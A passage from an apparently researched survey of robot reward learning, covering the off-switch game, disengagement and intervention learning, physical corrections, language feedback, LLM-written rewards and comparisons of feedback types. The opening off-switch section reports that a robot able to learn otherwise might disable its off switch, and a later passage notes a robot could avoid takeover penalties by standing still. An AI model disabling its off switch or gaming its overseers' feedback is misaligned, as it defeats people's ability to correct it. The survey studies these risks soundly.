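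Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that designers who make a robot less sure than its evidence warrants also make its choices worse. In their simulations, this effect grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from. They also acknowledge that the off switch is the only source of information in their game. A robot that could learn in other ways might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act. Reward learning gives robots other ways to learn, and each piece of feedback also reduces the uncertainty that makes the switch worth keeping.

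Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, argue that the original analysis isn't fully game-theoretic, because it treats the person as an irrational player. They also call its assumptions of a normal distribution and a specific formula for human error unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) recasts the problem as a game in which one player has private information that the other must infer from the first player's move. It keeps the original's warning that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what people want and believes they are irrational.

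### Predicting where a person will take over

Companies that test self-driving vehicles record disengagements, the moments when a person switches off the automatic driving and takes control. They mostly use these records to measure progress and find faults. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) used disengagements to teach a small wheeled robot to drive on sidewalks.

A person followed the robot with a remote control and took over when it hit or was about to hit an obstacle, or when it drove or was about to drive into the street or a driveway. They then steered it back onto the sidewalk and returned control. The data covered 17.4 km and six hours of driving, with 1,926 disengagements, or about one every 9 metres.

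1. A neural network took in the current camera image and a planned series of steering commands, and learned to predict the probability of disengagement at each coming step. Disengagements were rare in the data, so Kahn and colleagues made sure that half the examples in each training batch ended in one.
2. While driving, the robot sampled about 8,000 steering plans at a time and looked for the one with the lowest total probability of disengagement.
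3. It carried out the first command of that plan, took a new image and planned again.

On 2.3 km of new sidewalk, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for behavioural cloning. Kahn and colleagues then let it drive another 1.3 km and trained it further on the data from that drive. Its average on that stretch rose from 101 to 218 metres. Because both tests used the same sidewalk, the improvement may partly reflect familiarity with it.

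Nobody told the robot what its task was, but the network's plans controlled only its steering. If they had also controlled its speed, the robot might have avoided disengagements by standing still.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

A takeover also includes the person's own driving, which the robot is usually trained to copy. In interactive imitation learning, a person steps in when the robot goes wrong, and the person's actions are added to the examples the robot learns from by supervised learning. These examples cover the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to, so in theory its loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, rather than to the square of that number as in ordinary behavior cloning.

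The actions a person takes during a takeover may be poor examples to copy. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the danger earlier. The method gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each takeover and 0 to every other step. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to behave in ways that give people no reason to step in. The person's actions go into the training data, but the robot doesn't have to imitate them.

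The method assumes that people recognise mistakes more reliably than they correct them. To test this, Luo and colleagues simulated teachers that acted badly but judged separately, and often more accurately, when the robot was going wrong. In a walking task, one teacher's policy scored about 20 percent of the reference score. Robots trained with the penalty reached 103 percent, while the best imitation method reached 20 percent. When the takeovers came at random moments, the penalty method fell to 19 percent, so nearly all of its advantage came from the timing of the takeovers.

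Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise a real robot arm with a 3D mouse. After 20 minutes of training, including resets, the arm succeeded every time at fitting a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm to spare. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95 percent success rate. The operator was an expert, and the simulated teachers missed only about 5 percent of the moments that called for a takeover, so neither test shows how well the method works with an ordinary, distracted supervisor.

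The choice of learning algorithm also matters. Kahn and colleagues had tried the same reward (−1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise) with an older reinforcement learning method, and their robot averaged 2 metres before someone had to take over. They didn't have the original code for that method and couldn't reproduce its conditions exactly.

RLIF is a borderline case of reward learning. Its penalties come only from a person, but RLIF trains the policy on them directly and leaves no model that could predict takeovers for a new robot. LaND does learn a model that predicts takeovers, but it predicts one supervisor's reactions to one robot, and a more tolerant supervisor would have produced a different model.

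### How well people intervene

Recent work with people supports the assumption behind RLIF. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it trained on three tasks. When they corrected the robot, their action was better than its own only 52 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for choosing between the two at random. Every participant was also less efficient when intervening than when demonstrating. The paper concludes that a robot should use corrections as loose guidance.

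The participants tended to take over when the robot's progress stalled. This helps any method that penalises takeovers, because a robot can't avoid the penalty by doing nothing. But a takeover may then be a sign of impatience rather than danger, and the robot should learn different things from each.

Intervening gets harder as robots become more complicated. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, treats people's interventions as a mixture of good and bad examples. The paper cites earlier research in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made a robot's hand jump, and its performance dropped afterwards.

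*UniIntervene++* (2026) gives most of the supervisor's job to a second learning system, which decides when to interrupt the robot, what corrective action to take and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort. This saves human time, but the software's interruptions add no new human judgement about what the robot should do.

### From one push to a whole path

Robot arms that work beside people usually give way when pushed and return to their planned path when the person lets go. Someone who wants the arm to carry a mug lower therefore has to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) instead treat the push as evidence that the robot's reward function is wrong.

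A push lasts a moment and a reward applies to a whole path, so the robot first has to guess which path the person wanted. It bends its plan $\xi_R$ into a new path $\xi_H$:

$$\xi_H=\xi_R+\mu A^{-1}U_H$$

Here $U_H$ is the push, which is zero except at the moment of contact, and $\mu$ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix $A$ determines how the bend spreads along the path. Suppose the path has five points with fixed ends, and a push moves the middle one by 4 cm. If $A$ penalises differences in displacement between neighbouring points, the points move by 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0 cm. Bajcsy and colleagues used a matrix based on acceleration, which produces a rounder curve.

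The reward is again a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height above the table. With $\Phi$ for a path's feature totals and $\theta$ for the weights, the robot compares the bent path with its plan and updates

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\left[\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. As in maximum-entropy IRL, a feature's weight goes up if the person's path has more of it than the robot's. The robot then replans the rest of the movement with the new weights, so a push away from one obstacle also makes it keep its distance from the next. Simply bending the path would change only the part near the push. In a simulation by Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, a robot that bent its path without learning needed more corrections to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop.

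Ten people tried the method on a real arm that carried a cup. Their task was to teach it to keep the cup upright, carry it close to the table or avoid a laptop. The learning arm required significantly less force and less contact time than the springy arm, and its movements were closer to the target. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the learning arm 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the springy arm 1.7, but they found the learning arm no more predictable. All ten had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had shown them the desired path beforehand. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a given goal by pushing, but leaves open whether a robot can work out preferences that nobody has spelled out.

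A push can also change weights that the owner didn't mean to change. Suppose the robot starts with weights of −0.5 for each step and 0 for each rug step, and the owner's push moves it from its 4-step path over the rug to the 6-step detour. The detour has two more steps and two fewer rug steps. With $\alpha=0.3$, the rug weight falls to −0.6, as it should, but the step weight rises to +0.1, so the robot now earns reward for every extra step.

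Losey and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming that people try to fix one thing at a time. The robot puts all features on a common scale, finds the one that the push changed most, and updates only that feature's weight. If the robot divides each count by its largest value in the example, the rug count changes by 1 and the step count by a third, so it updates only the rug weight.

They tested this rule with a simulated person who wanted a cup closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. The person had to correct the robot during 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated every weight. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two rules did equally well. In a study with 12 people, updating one weight at a time led to a more accurate reward when both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong. When only the height was wrong,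 updating every weight gave a better estimate of how much height mattered.

A person may also need to push a robot several times to make one change to its motion. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore presents a method that interprets connected pushes together, whereas earlier methods treated each one separately.

All these methods need a list of features, and a robot whose list doesn't include rugs can't learn to avoid them. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, replace the weighted sum with a neural network that doesn't need a list. They train the network to score the corrected part of the movement above slightly altered versions of it.

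### Editing the behaviour afterwards

A person who edits a robot's path after it has finished moving can take their time and doesn't have to push against a moving arm. However, the edit comes too late to prevent a mistake such as driving over a rug. Jeon and colleagues treat the edit as a comparison in which the person prefers the improved path to the original. Redrawing the route to avoid the rug therefore counts the same as watching videos of both routes and choosing the one that avoids it.

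Under this reading, the edited path need not be the best possible, which is sensible because people often fix the worst part and stop. If the robot treated the edited path as a full demonstration, it would also learn from everything the person had left unchanged.

### Why silence is weak evidence of approval

Both LaND and RLIF treat a step without an intervention as acceptable. In the stop calculation, though, one uninterrupted drive is only weak evidence that the owner doesn't mind the rug. If the owner watches the robot cross it, the probability of not pressing stop is 0.82 under A and 0.97 under B, so the belief in A falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. The change is small because even an owner who minds the rug usually does better to let the robot finish.

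Small errors add up if the robot treats every silence as a deliberate choice. After ten crossings without a stop, its belief in A would fall to 0.15. That belief should still be 0.50 if the owner was out of the room each time, or 0.31 if the owner had an even chance of watching each crossing. A robot usually has no record of who was watching, and lapses are likely because constant monitoring is, as Kahn and colleagues describe it, "tedious and costly".

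Even an attentive person reacts late. Suppose a robot acts ten times a second and its supervisor takes half a second to respond. RLIF penalises the step just before the takeover, several steps after the mistake, and gives the mistake itself a 0, the same as good behaviour. Reinforcement learning passes some of the penalty back to earlier steps, but harmless steps closer to the takeover get more of it than the mistake does. To distinguish those steps from the mistake, the robot needs other runs in which they didn't lead to a takeover.

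A supervisor will miss some harm. An owner on the sofa may not see that the wheels are muddy, just as the people who judged the robot hand through a single camera couldn't see that it was holding nothing. More hours of silent supervision from the same position won't correct this kind of error and will make the robot more confident in it.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask for supervision when it is uncertain. This would save the supervisor's time and make the supervisor's silence more informative, because the supervisor would have agreed to watch.

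## Language: instructions, descriptions and narrated demonstrations

When someone pushes or stops a robot, it has to infer what they wanted. With language, they can tell it to keep off the rug, explain why, or refer to a rug that isn't in the room yet. But language leaves a lot out, so the system has to fill the gaps with assumptions about the speaker or with information a language model learned in training.

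### Setting a task or revealing a preference

Most systems that follow instructions use them only to set a task. "Fetch the cup" has no further effect once the robot has brought the cup. In reward learning, the same sentence is also evidence about what the speaker values, so it should affect what the robot does later without instructions. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who tells a booking agent, "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The agent should book that flight and also learn that the customer may prefer JetBlue in general.

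Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, sort what people say to a learning agent by what it refers to.

- Evaluations, such as "good job", judge what the agent just did.
- Instructions, such as "you should have gone left", pick out an action or a route.
- Descriptions, such as "rugs are bad", refer to a feature of the world wherever it occurs.

After the robot takes the detour around the rug, "Good job" is evidence in favour of everything on that route, including the six steps and the arrival, without singling out the rug, while "Rugs are bad" is evidence about the rug alone and still applies after someone moves the sofa.

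### Literal and pragmatic reading

Jeon and colleagues discuss the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot could comply by doing nothing, but a person who wanted that would have asked for it. Pragmatic inference means working out what people mean by considering what they could have said instead. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the sentence "I ate some of the cookies". Listeners conclude that some cookies are left, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

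The reward-rational choice formula supports such inferences if its choice set contains what the owner could have said. Suppose there are only two possible utterances, and each stands for all the routes that fit it, weighted equally. As before, the owner minds wheels on the rug under hypothesis A and doesn't under hypothesis B.

| Utterance | Routes that fit | Average return under A | Average return under B |
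|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep off the rug" | Around the rug, stay put | 1 | 1 |
| "Reach the far side" | Over the rug, around the rug | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With a rationality coefficient of $\beta=1$,

$$P(\text{keep off}\mid A)=\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{1.5}}=0.38,\qquad P(\text{keep off}\mid B)=\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{2.5}}=0.18$$

If the robot starts with equal belief in A and B, hearing "keep off the rug" raises its belief in A to 0.67. Driving over the rug then has an average return of 1.65, the detour returns 2 and staying put returns 0, so the robot takes the detour. A robot that picked at random among the routes that avoid the rug would stay put half the time.

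The result depends on what else the robot thinks the owner might have said.

| Assumed alternatives to "keep off the rug" | Its probability under A | Its probability under B | New belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drive over the rug" | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| "Reach the far side" | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| "Reach the far side" or "go around the rug" | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| "Stay where you are" | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

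In the last row the robot learns nothing about the rug, because neither utterance covers a route that crosses it.

Jeon and colleagues note that this use of their formula is equivalent to the rational speech acts model from cognitive science. That model starts with an imaginary listener who knows only the dictionary meanings of words. A speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and the real listener infers the speaker's meaning from that choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed inverse reward design, which treats a hand-written reward as evidence. They describe it as the same kind of reasoning, with the reward's designer as the speaker.

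A system could leave this reasoning to a large language model. *PragReST* (2026) cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models struggled with pragmatic inference, and it trains models to do better by using problems they generate themselves. But general skill at pragmatic inference won't reveal a particular person's tastes. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), the instruction "Prepare food" leaves open which item to use, whether to wash or cut it, and where to put it. The paper's benchmark covers 290 such preferences, which an agent has to infer from the person's earlier behaviour.

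### Learning from whatever a teacher types

Sumers and colleagues wanted to learn from ordinary chat messages instead of a fixed set of commands. Their 2020 method treats the tone of a message as a measurement of the reward:

$$\zeta=f\cdot w+\text{noise}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the message's sentiment, $f$ lists the features it refers to, and $w$ is the vector of unknown reward weights.

1. A standard sentiment analyser scores the message from −30 to 30.
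2. A classifier decides whether it is an evaluation, an instruction or a description. The features are then those of the agent's last route, those of the place the message mentions, or those it names.
3. Bayesian linear regression adjusts the weights to account for the score.

To collect messages, the researchers had 104 pairs of people play a ten-round game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around a field of coloured shapes. The other, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth and sent advice after each round. Teachers gave evaluations in 63 percent of rounds, descriptions in 34 percent and instructions in only 6 percent, probably because saying which shapes are good is easier than spelling out a whole route. They tended to describe at first and switch to praise as the learner improved.

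Another 148 people then taught software learners. A learner that took messages literally averaged 35 percent of the highest possible score. A "pragmatic" version averaged 43 percent, close to the 44 percent of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. The pragmatic version also counted a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as praise and lowered the weights of features the teacher hadn't mentioned. When the researchers replayed only descriptions from the earlier games, these two rules raised the score from 41 to 58 percent.

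In this game, teachers conveyed which shapes were good, while the researchers listed the features and the synonyms for each colour and tuned the strength of the pragmatic rules. They also trained a neural network to work out the meanings of messages from other teachers' games. It scored 35 percent and misinterpreted negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

### Instructions for now, descriptions for later

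An owner standing beside the robot might say "go left", but one about to leave for a month would do better to say "rugs are bad". In their 2022 work, Sumers and colleagues model this choice with a horizon $H$, the number of decisions the listener will make after hearing the message. The value of an utterance $u$ to the speaker is

$$U(u)=\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u)+\left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

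where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the reward the listener can expect in the situation both can see, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average over situations that might come up later. With $H=1$ only the present counts, and with $H=4$ the future has three quarters of the weight.

They tested the model with a game about picking mushrooms. Participants played guides who knew how much each colour and texture was worth. The guides chose one message from a menu for each tourist. An instruction named a mushroom to take, and a tourist who couldn't find it would pick at random. A description gave the value of one feature, such as "spotted is +1". The guides saw only the first patch of mushrooms, and each tourist visited one, two or four patches. The final data contained 2,772 messages from 99 people, who mostly gave instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips.

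The researchers then compared ways of interpreting these messages. The table shows the average reward each listener would earn in new patches. A listener who knew every value would earn 1.75.

| How the listener reads the message | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| Assuming the guide thinks only of the visible patch | 0.83 |
| Assuming the guide thinks of four patches | 0.91 |
| Knowing the tourist's actual number of patches | 0.93 |
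| Inferring the horizon from the message itself | 0.94 |

A listener can infer the horizon because an instruction suggests that the guide was thinking about the patch in front of them, while a description suggests a longer view. Without this inference, the listener may assume a longer horizon when the speaker was thinking only of the present. The researchers' earlier simulations, in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), show that such a listener generalises too far and can do worse than with a literal reading. For example, if an owner told a robot to "go left" because of a spilled drink, the robot could wrongly conclude that the owner always prefers the left.

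Pragmatic inference helped only with instructions, where the gain averaged 0.42. With descriptions it lost 0.07. In the model, guides exaggerate when that leads to better choices, such as by saying "spotted is +2" when the true value is +1. The listener therefore partly discounts the stated numbers, but real guides almost always told the truth. The rules from 2020 had helped most with descriptions, probably because they added an assumption about what teachers leave out without discounting what they say.

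Participants chose from a menu and worked with values the researchers had assigned, so the listener knew every possible alternative. A robot in somebody's home would not know all the alternatives.

### The reason inside the wording

"Go around the rug" and "keep to the left" might pick out the same route, but only the first mentions the rug. If a system scores an utterance purely by the routes that fit it, as Jeon and colleagues do, it gives both the same meaning. Lin and colleagues keep this extra information by assuming that speakers sometimes choose words to get the right action and sometimes to describe their preferences:

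$$P(u\mid R)=\alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u\mid R)+(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u\mid R)$$

The first term is the probability that a speaker would use the words to pick out the best available option, and the second is the probability that they would use them to describe what they like in general. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the tests. If the JetBlue flight the customer asked for was also expensive, the choice alone might suggest a taste for expensive flights, but the wording suggests that the customer chose it for the airline.

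To test the model, Lin and colleagues had pairs of people play a flight-booking game. One player, the customer, received preferences over eight features, such as price and airline, and described the flight they wanted from each set of three. The other player, the assistant, could ask for a description or risk a guess. The researchers collected 2,568 messages and measured how often each version of the model then picked the customer's best flight from new sets of three.

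| Evidence used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Only the flight the message refers to | 52.8% |
| Only the wording | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Guessing would give 33 percent, and knowing three of the eight features perfectly would give 60 percent. Wording helped most when there were few messages. People tended to repeat the same prominent features, so later messages added less. Each new choice, however, still gave some information about all eight features.

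Adding the choice to the wording improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. A system that always relied on the right one of the two would have reached 62.9 percent, but a sentence such as "i like the cheap jetblue flight" doesn't show whether the speaker likes JetBlue or is only identifying a flight. The test also used the 91 games in which pairs had communicated best, so ordinary conversation would probably be harder.

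### Comparative remarks

Someone watching a robot arm may not know the ideal movement but can say "move slower" or "move farther from the stove". In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) turn such remarks into comparisons. Neural networks represent each movement as a point in a space and each remark as a direction, so adding the direction to the point gives an imaginary improved version of the movement.

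Suppose the first coordinate is speed and the second is distance from the stove, though the real coordinates have no such names. The arm's movement is at (5, 2), and the owner says "move farther from the stove", which adds (0, 1).

1. The owner presumably prefers the improved movement at (5, 3) to the original at (5, 2). The reward model learns this through the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. The owner could have said "move slower" instead, which would have led to (4, 2). The method assumes that the owner also prefers (5, 3) to this, because people ask for the change that would help most.

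The second step is a form of pragmatic inference. In simulation, using both steps gave better results than using either alone. But the simulated people were programmed to favour the most valuable change, while a real person may mention whatever is easiest to put into words.

Ten people then tried the method on a real arm that had to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a hot pan. They trained the arm with both remarks and ordinary pairwise comparisons, and half of them started with each method. Answering took 11 percent less time with remarks, including typing, partly because people had to watch only one movement instead of two. People rated the system 24 percent higher on average when they used remarks, and the movements it chose as best also got higher ratings over the whole session. Eight people found comparisons convenient, while six found remarks convenient.

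The person decides which way the movement should change, but the meaning of "farther" comes from training data. For the real arm, that data consisted of 321 recorded movements paired with sentences about how they differed. GPT-3.5 wrote many of the sentences. The system can't use a remark about an object that wasn't in the data.

### Narrated demonstrations

An owner who says "I'm going around the rug" while driving gives a reason that a silent demonstration leaves out. In *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations*, Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki (2018) used head-mounted cameras and microphones to record people moving household objects and explaining what they were doing.

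The system cuts the video wherever the sentence changes. It treats the last frames of each piece as examples of what the sentence describes and the first frames as counterexamples. If the teacher says "the orange is in the bowl", the counterexamples show the same orange and bowl before the orange went in. The detector therefore has to learn how the objects are arranged, not just recognise them.

A detector trained only on labelled photographs was right 51 percent of the time about whether one object was in, behind, or to the left or right of another (guessing would give 50 percent). After training on fourteen videos, it was right 92 percent of the time. With randomly chosen counterexamples from the photographs, its accuracy stayed at 50 percent.

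Tung and colleagues then used the detector as a reward to train a simulated arm to put objects in containers. The arm succeeded in 88 percent of trials with familiar objects and 50 percent with new ones, compared with 96 and 78 percent when it trained on the simulator's true reward. The system learned to recognise objects from large collections of labelled images. The teachers showed it what "in" and "behind" look like, but not which arrangement a person wants, so someone still has to specify a goal such as having the orange in the bowl.

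*Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations and language to learn preferences. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from my laptop", a language model marks the parts of the scene that don't matter, and training discourages the reward from depending on them. If the instruction is vague, the language model uses the demonstration to clarify it. The method needs fewer demonstrations than it would without the marks, but it relies on the marks being correct. If the language model wrongly marks a rug as irrelevant, the robot may not learn to avoid the rug from a demonstration that goes around it.

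### Reward functions that a language model writes

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, have GPT-4 write the reward function as program code.

1. A person states the goal in a sentence, such as "push the chair to the marked position".
2. GPT-4 receives the sentence along with an expert's outline of the robot and the objects in Python, and writes a reward function that gives partial credit for progress.
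3. The system runs the code and sends any error messages back to GPT-4, which cuts the share of faulty programs from 10 percent to almost zero.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the reward. The person watches a video of the result and comments on it, and GPT-4 revises the code.

Even without comments, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. The comparison was demanding because the researchers had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards.

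In one test of the comments, the instruction was for a simulated four-legged robot to lie down. The robot ended up on the wrong side, and a comment about which way its torso should face fixed this. In another test, a robot had to stack one cube on another. When GPT-4 had been given an expert's reward code for a different task as an example, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 percent. The improvement was smaller without the example. The researchers looked only at the videos and learning curves, but they gave the comments themselves, so the tests don't show how well other users would do.

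The person supplies very little of such a reward. Given the two-word instruction "Lie down", GPT-4 chose every term and weight in the code. If an owner says "cross the room", a language model might add a penalty for driving over the rug because many people dislike wheel marks. The model acts as a prior, which saves a typical owner some trouble but may be wrong for an unusual one. Comments correct only the problems that the person notices in the video.

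The person contributes even less in the main algorithm of *Eureka* (2023). A language model writes a batch of reward functions, and a fitness function scores the result of training on each. The model then receives the best reward function, with a summary of how it did, and writes another batch. The fitness function is part of the input, so someone has already defined success in code.

### Models that judge behaviour against a description

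A language model can instead supply the reward directly. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) had users describe the behaviour they wanted, or give a few examples of it, once at the start. GPT-3 then evaluated the agent's behaviour throughout training, and these evaluations served as the reward. On three tasks, the resulting agents matched users' objectives better than agents trained with reward functions fitted by supervised learning.

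For robots, the judge is usually a vision-language model that watches a video. *D&A* (2026) finds that these models show confirmation bias. When they are given the instruction, their scores tend to rise as the video goes on, whether or not the robot succeeds. To counter this, *D&A* has one model describe the video without seeing the instruction, so that the instruction can't bias the description. Another model then scores the description against an explicit criterion for success. *RoboReward* also finds that vision-language models are much worse at judging robot behaviour than at judging text or images.

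Written critiques give a system more detail than a single score because they can identify which part of an answer is wrong. *Text2Grad* (2025) trains a reward model on critiques and on labels for the stretches of text they refer to. On programming tasks, removing the written reasoning and keeping only the labels lowered the average score by 6.9 percentage points. The good examples in these tasks came from GPT-4o and the bad ones from GPT-3.5, so the standard of quality came mainly from the choice of models rather than people's comparisons.

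A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each, which a model can check one at a time. Whoever sets the points decides the trade-offs. Suppose one rubric for the robot gives 3 points for reaching the far side and 1 for keeping off the rug, and another reverses those points. The detour around the rug earns 4 points under both, so the robot behaves the same under either. If the sofa blocks the detour, the robot crosses the rug under the first rubric and stays where it is under the second. An owner who asked a language model to turn "cross the room, but mind the rug" into a rubric could get either one, and wouldn't see a difference in the robot's behavior until something blocked the detour.

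## Comparing, combining and choosing feedback types

Some types of feedback take more effort to give than others, and some narrow down the reward much further. A robot in a real home would probably get a mixture of types, so it needs a way to combine them and to decide which to ask for.

### How much each type rules out

Larian and colleagues measure what feedback leaves open by the volume of the feasible reward region, which is the set of reward functions consistent with everything the person has done so far. They assume that the teacher never makes mistakes and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Every piece of feedback then becomes one or more inequalities on the weights $w$:

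$$w\cdot\big(\Phi(\tau^{+})-\Phi(\tau^{-})\big)\ge 0$$

Here $\Phi(\tau)$ is the vector of a trajectory's discounted feature totals, $\tau^{+}$ is the trajectory the person prefers and $\tau^{-}$ is the alternative. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the best behaviour, so it is enough to consider weight vectors of length at most 1. With two features, these vectors fill a disk. The first inequality cuts the disk in half, and later ones leave a wedge. The volume is the wedge's share of the disk.

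The types differ in which trajectories they rank and in what they demand of the person.

| Feedback | What it ranks | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The route shown above every other route from the same start | The skill to do the task |
| Comparison | One route above another, from any start | Time to watch two clips |
| Correction | The corrected route above the robot's own, from the same start | A better idea, while the robot is moving |
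| Stop | The halted route above the same route completed | One press, but constant attention |

For a small grid world with two kinds of cell, Larian and colleagues drew random sets of feedback and measured the region of reward functions that each set left possible. At every set size they tried, from 1 to 20 pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. A single demonstration reduced the region to a narrow wedge, and later ones changed it little. Comparisons left a much larger region at first but nearly matched demonstrations by 15 to 20 pieces. The regions for corrections and stops levelled off early and remained much larger.

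With unlimited feedback of one type, the order changes. Comparisons leave the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. To see why, suppose the robot knows everything about its owner's preferences except the penalty $p$ for each step on the rug. An owner who drives the 6-step detour ranks it above the drive over the rug, so $p$ is at least 0.5. The owner also ranks it above staying put, but the robot already knew that. However often the owner repeats the detour, the robot won't learn which of the two rejected options the owner prefers.

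A comparison between those two options supplies the missing information. If the owner prefers the robot driving across the rug, which returns $3-2p$, to staying put, which returns 0, then $p$ is at most 1.5. If somebody then moves the sofa and the detour grows to 10 steps, the robot should not take it, because it is worth taking only if $p$ is above 1.5. One demonstration is equivalent to many comparisons, but the demonstrated route wins all of them, so they don't rank the other options against each other.

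The result for unlimited feedback follows almost directly from the definitions. In this model every type of feedback ranks pairs of trajectories, and unlimited comparisons cover every possible pair, so they include any ranking that another type could supply. The proofs only have to exclude special cases in which the other type implies all the same rankings. The results for finite budgets, in which demonstrations always stayed ahead, are a better guide for someone with time to give 20 pieces of feedback.

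Volume also treats every remaining uncertainty as equally important. In a second set of grid worlds, which contained lava, stops led to better policies than randomly chosen comparisons, although stops usually rule out less. The true reward had a weight of −8 for being on lava, by far the largest in magnitude. Stops were concentrated just before the robot entered the lava, so they were evidence about that weight. Two random routes seldom differed in how much lava they touched, so most comparisons were uninformative about the lava weight.

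### Choosing where to teach

Even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, so Larian and colleagues also choose the environments. Their method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), has three steps.

1. List every distinct inequality that any feedback could produce in any of the training environments.
2. Pick the environment that offers the most inequalities, then the one that adds the most new ones, and continue until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
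3. Within those environments, pick individual pieces of feedback in the same greedy way.

They tested HSCOT on 50 plain grid worlds and 50 with lava. Within each set, the layouts differed but the true reward was the same. They held out ten layouts in each set from teaching and measured the learned policy's regret on those. With HSCOT, regret was zero in the plain worlds and close to zero in the lava worlds, whichever type of feedback it used. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to clearly higher regret and covered only a small fraction of the inequalities.

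HSCOT needed about five environments to teach with demonstrations, seven with corrections or comparisons, and nine with stops. Stops were still the weakest feedback type in the lava worlds. Across one full set of 50 layouts, they left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three types left none.

HSCOT can list the inequalities only because its teacher already knows the true reward and the layout of every training environment. The experiments therefore show how short a well-planned set of lessons could be. A robot that is still learning the reward couldn't plan its own questions this way, and a human teacher would make mistakes that the simulated one did not.

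### Six types of feedback on ten tasks

Metz and colleagues compared feedback types by the agents each type produced. Six of their ten tasks used simulated bodies that run, walk or swim, one used a robot arm, and three involved driving. Programs rather than people generated the six types of feedback, using the true reward or expert agents trained on it.

- For ratings, the program sorted clips into ten bands by return and gave each a score from 1 to 10.
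- For comparisons, it chose the clip with the higher return and left out near-ties.
- For demonstrations, it recorded an expert agent, and the reward model learned to prefer the expert's behaviour to random behaviour.
- For corrections, the expert started from the same point as a weaker agent, and the program kept the expert's attempt if it had a higher return.
- For descriptions, it grouped similar pairs of states and actions and labelled each group with its average true reward.
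- For descriptive preferences, it compared two such groups.

Each dataset contained 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and then trained an agent on that model's rewards.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best agents, although demonstrations were best for the simulated swimmer. On three tasks, some feedback types produced agents as good as the experts. On others, including the swimmer and the four-legged "ant", every feedback type produced much worse agents than training on the true reward did. Other feedback types often matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice for language models.

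A description in this experiment is a number, the average true reward for a narrow group of similar moments, so the success of descriptions is not evidence about language. A reward model trained on comparisons has to infer which of 50 steps made one clip better, whereas a description nearly gives it the true reward. People could not easily supply 10,000 such numbers, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect.

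They also added random errors, using a scale meant to be comparable across feedback types. Descriptions were the most robust, while ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from overfitting to small differences between clips. The noise in demonstrations was less realistic because the program only altered the recorded states and actions slightly, whereas a clumsy driver's mistakes also lead to new situations.

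A reward model's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of the agent's performance. Some simulated humanoids reached nearly expert level with reward models that correlated only weakly with the true reward, while the ant agents did badly despite a high correlation. This may be partly because the researchers measured correlation on recorded clips, and a trained agent can end up in situations the clips don't cover. Two reward functions can also differ at every step and still have the same optimal policy, as potential-based shaping shows.

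### Multiplying the evidence

Jeon and colleagues combine different types of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods:

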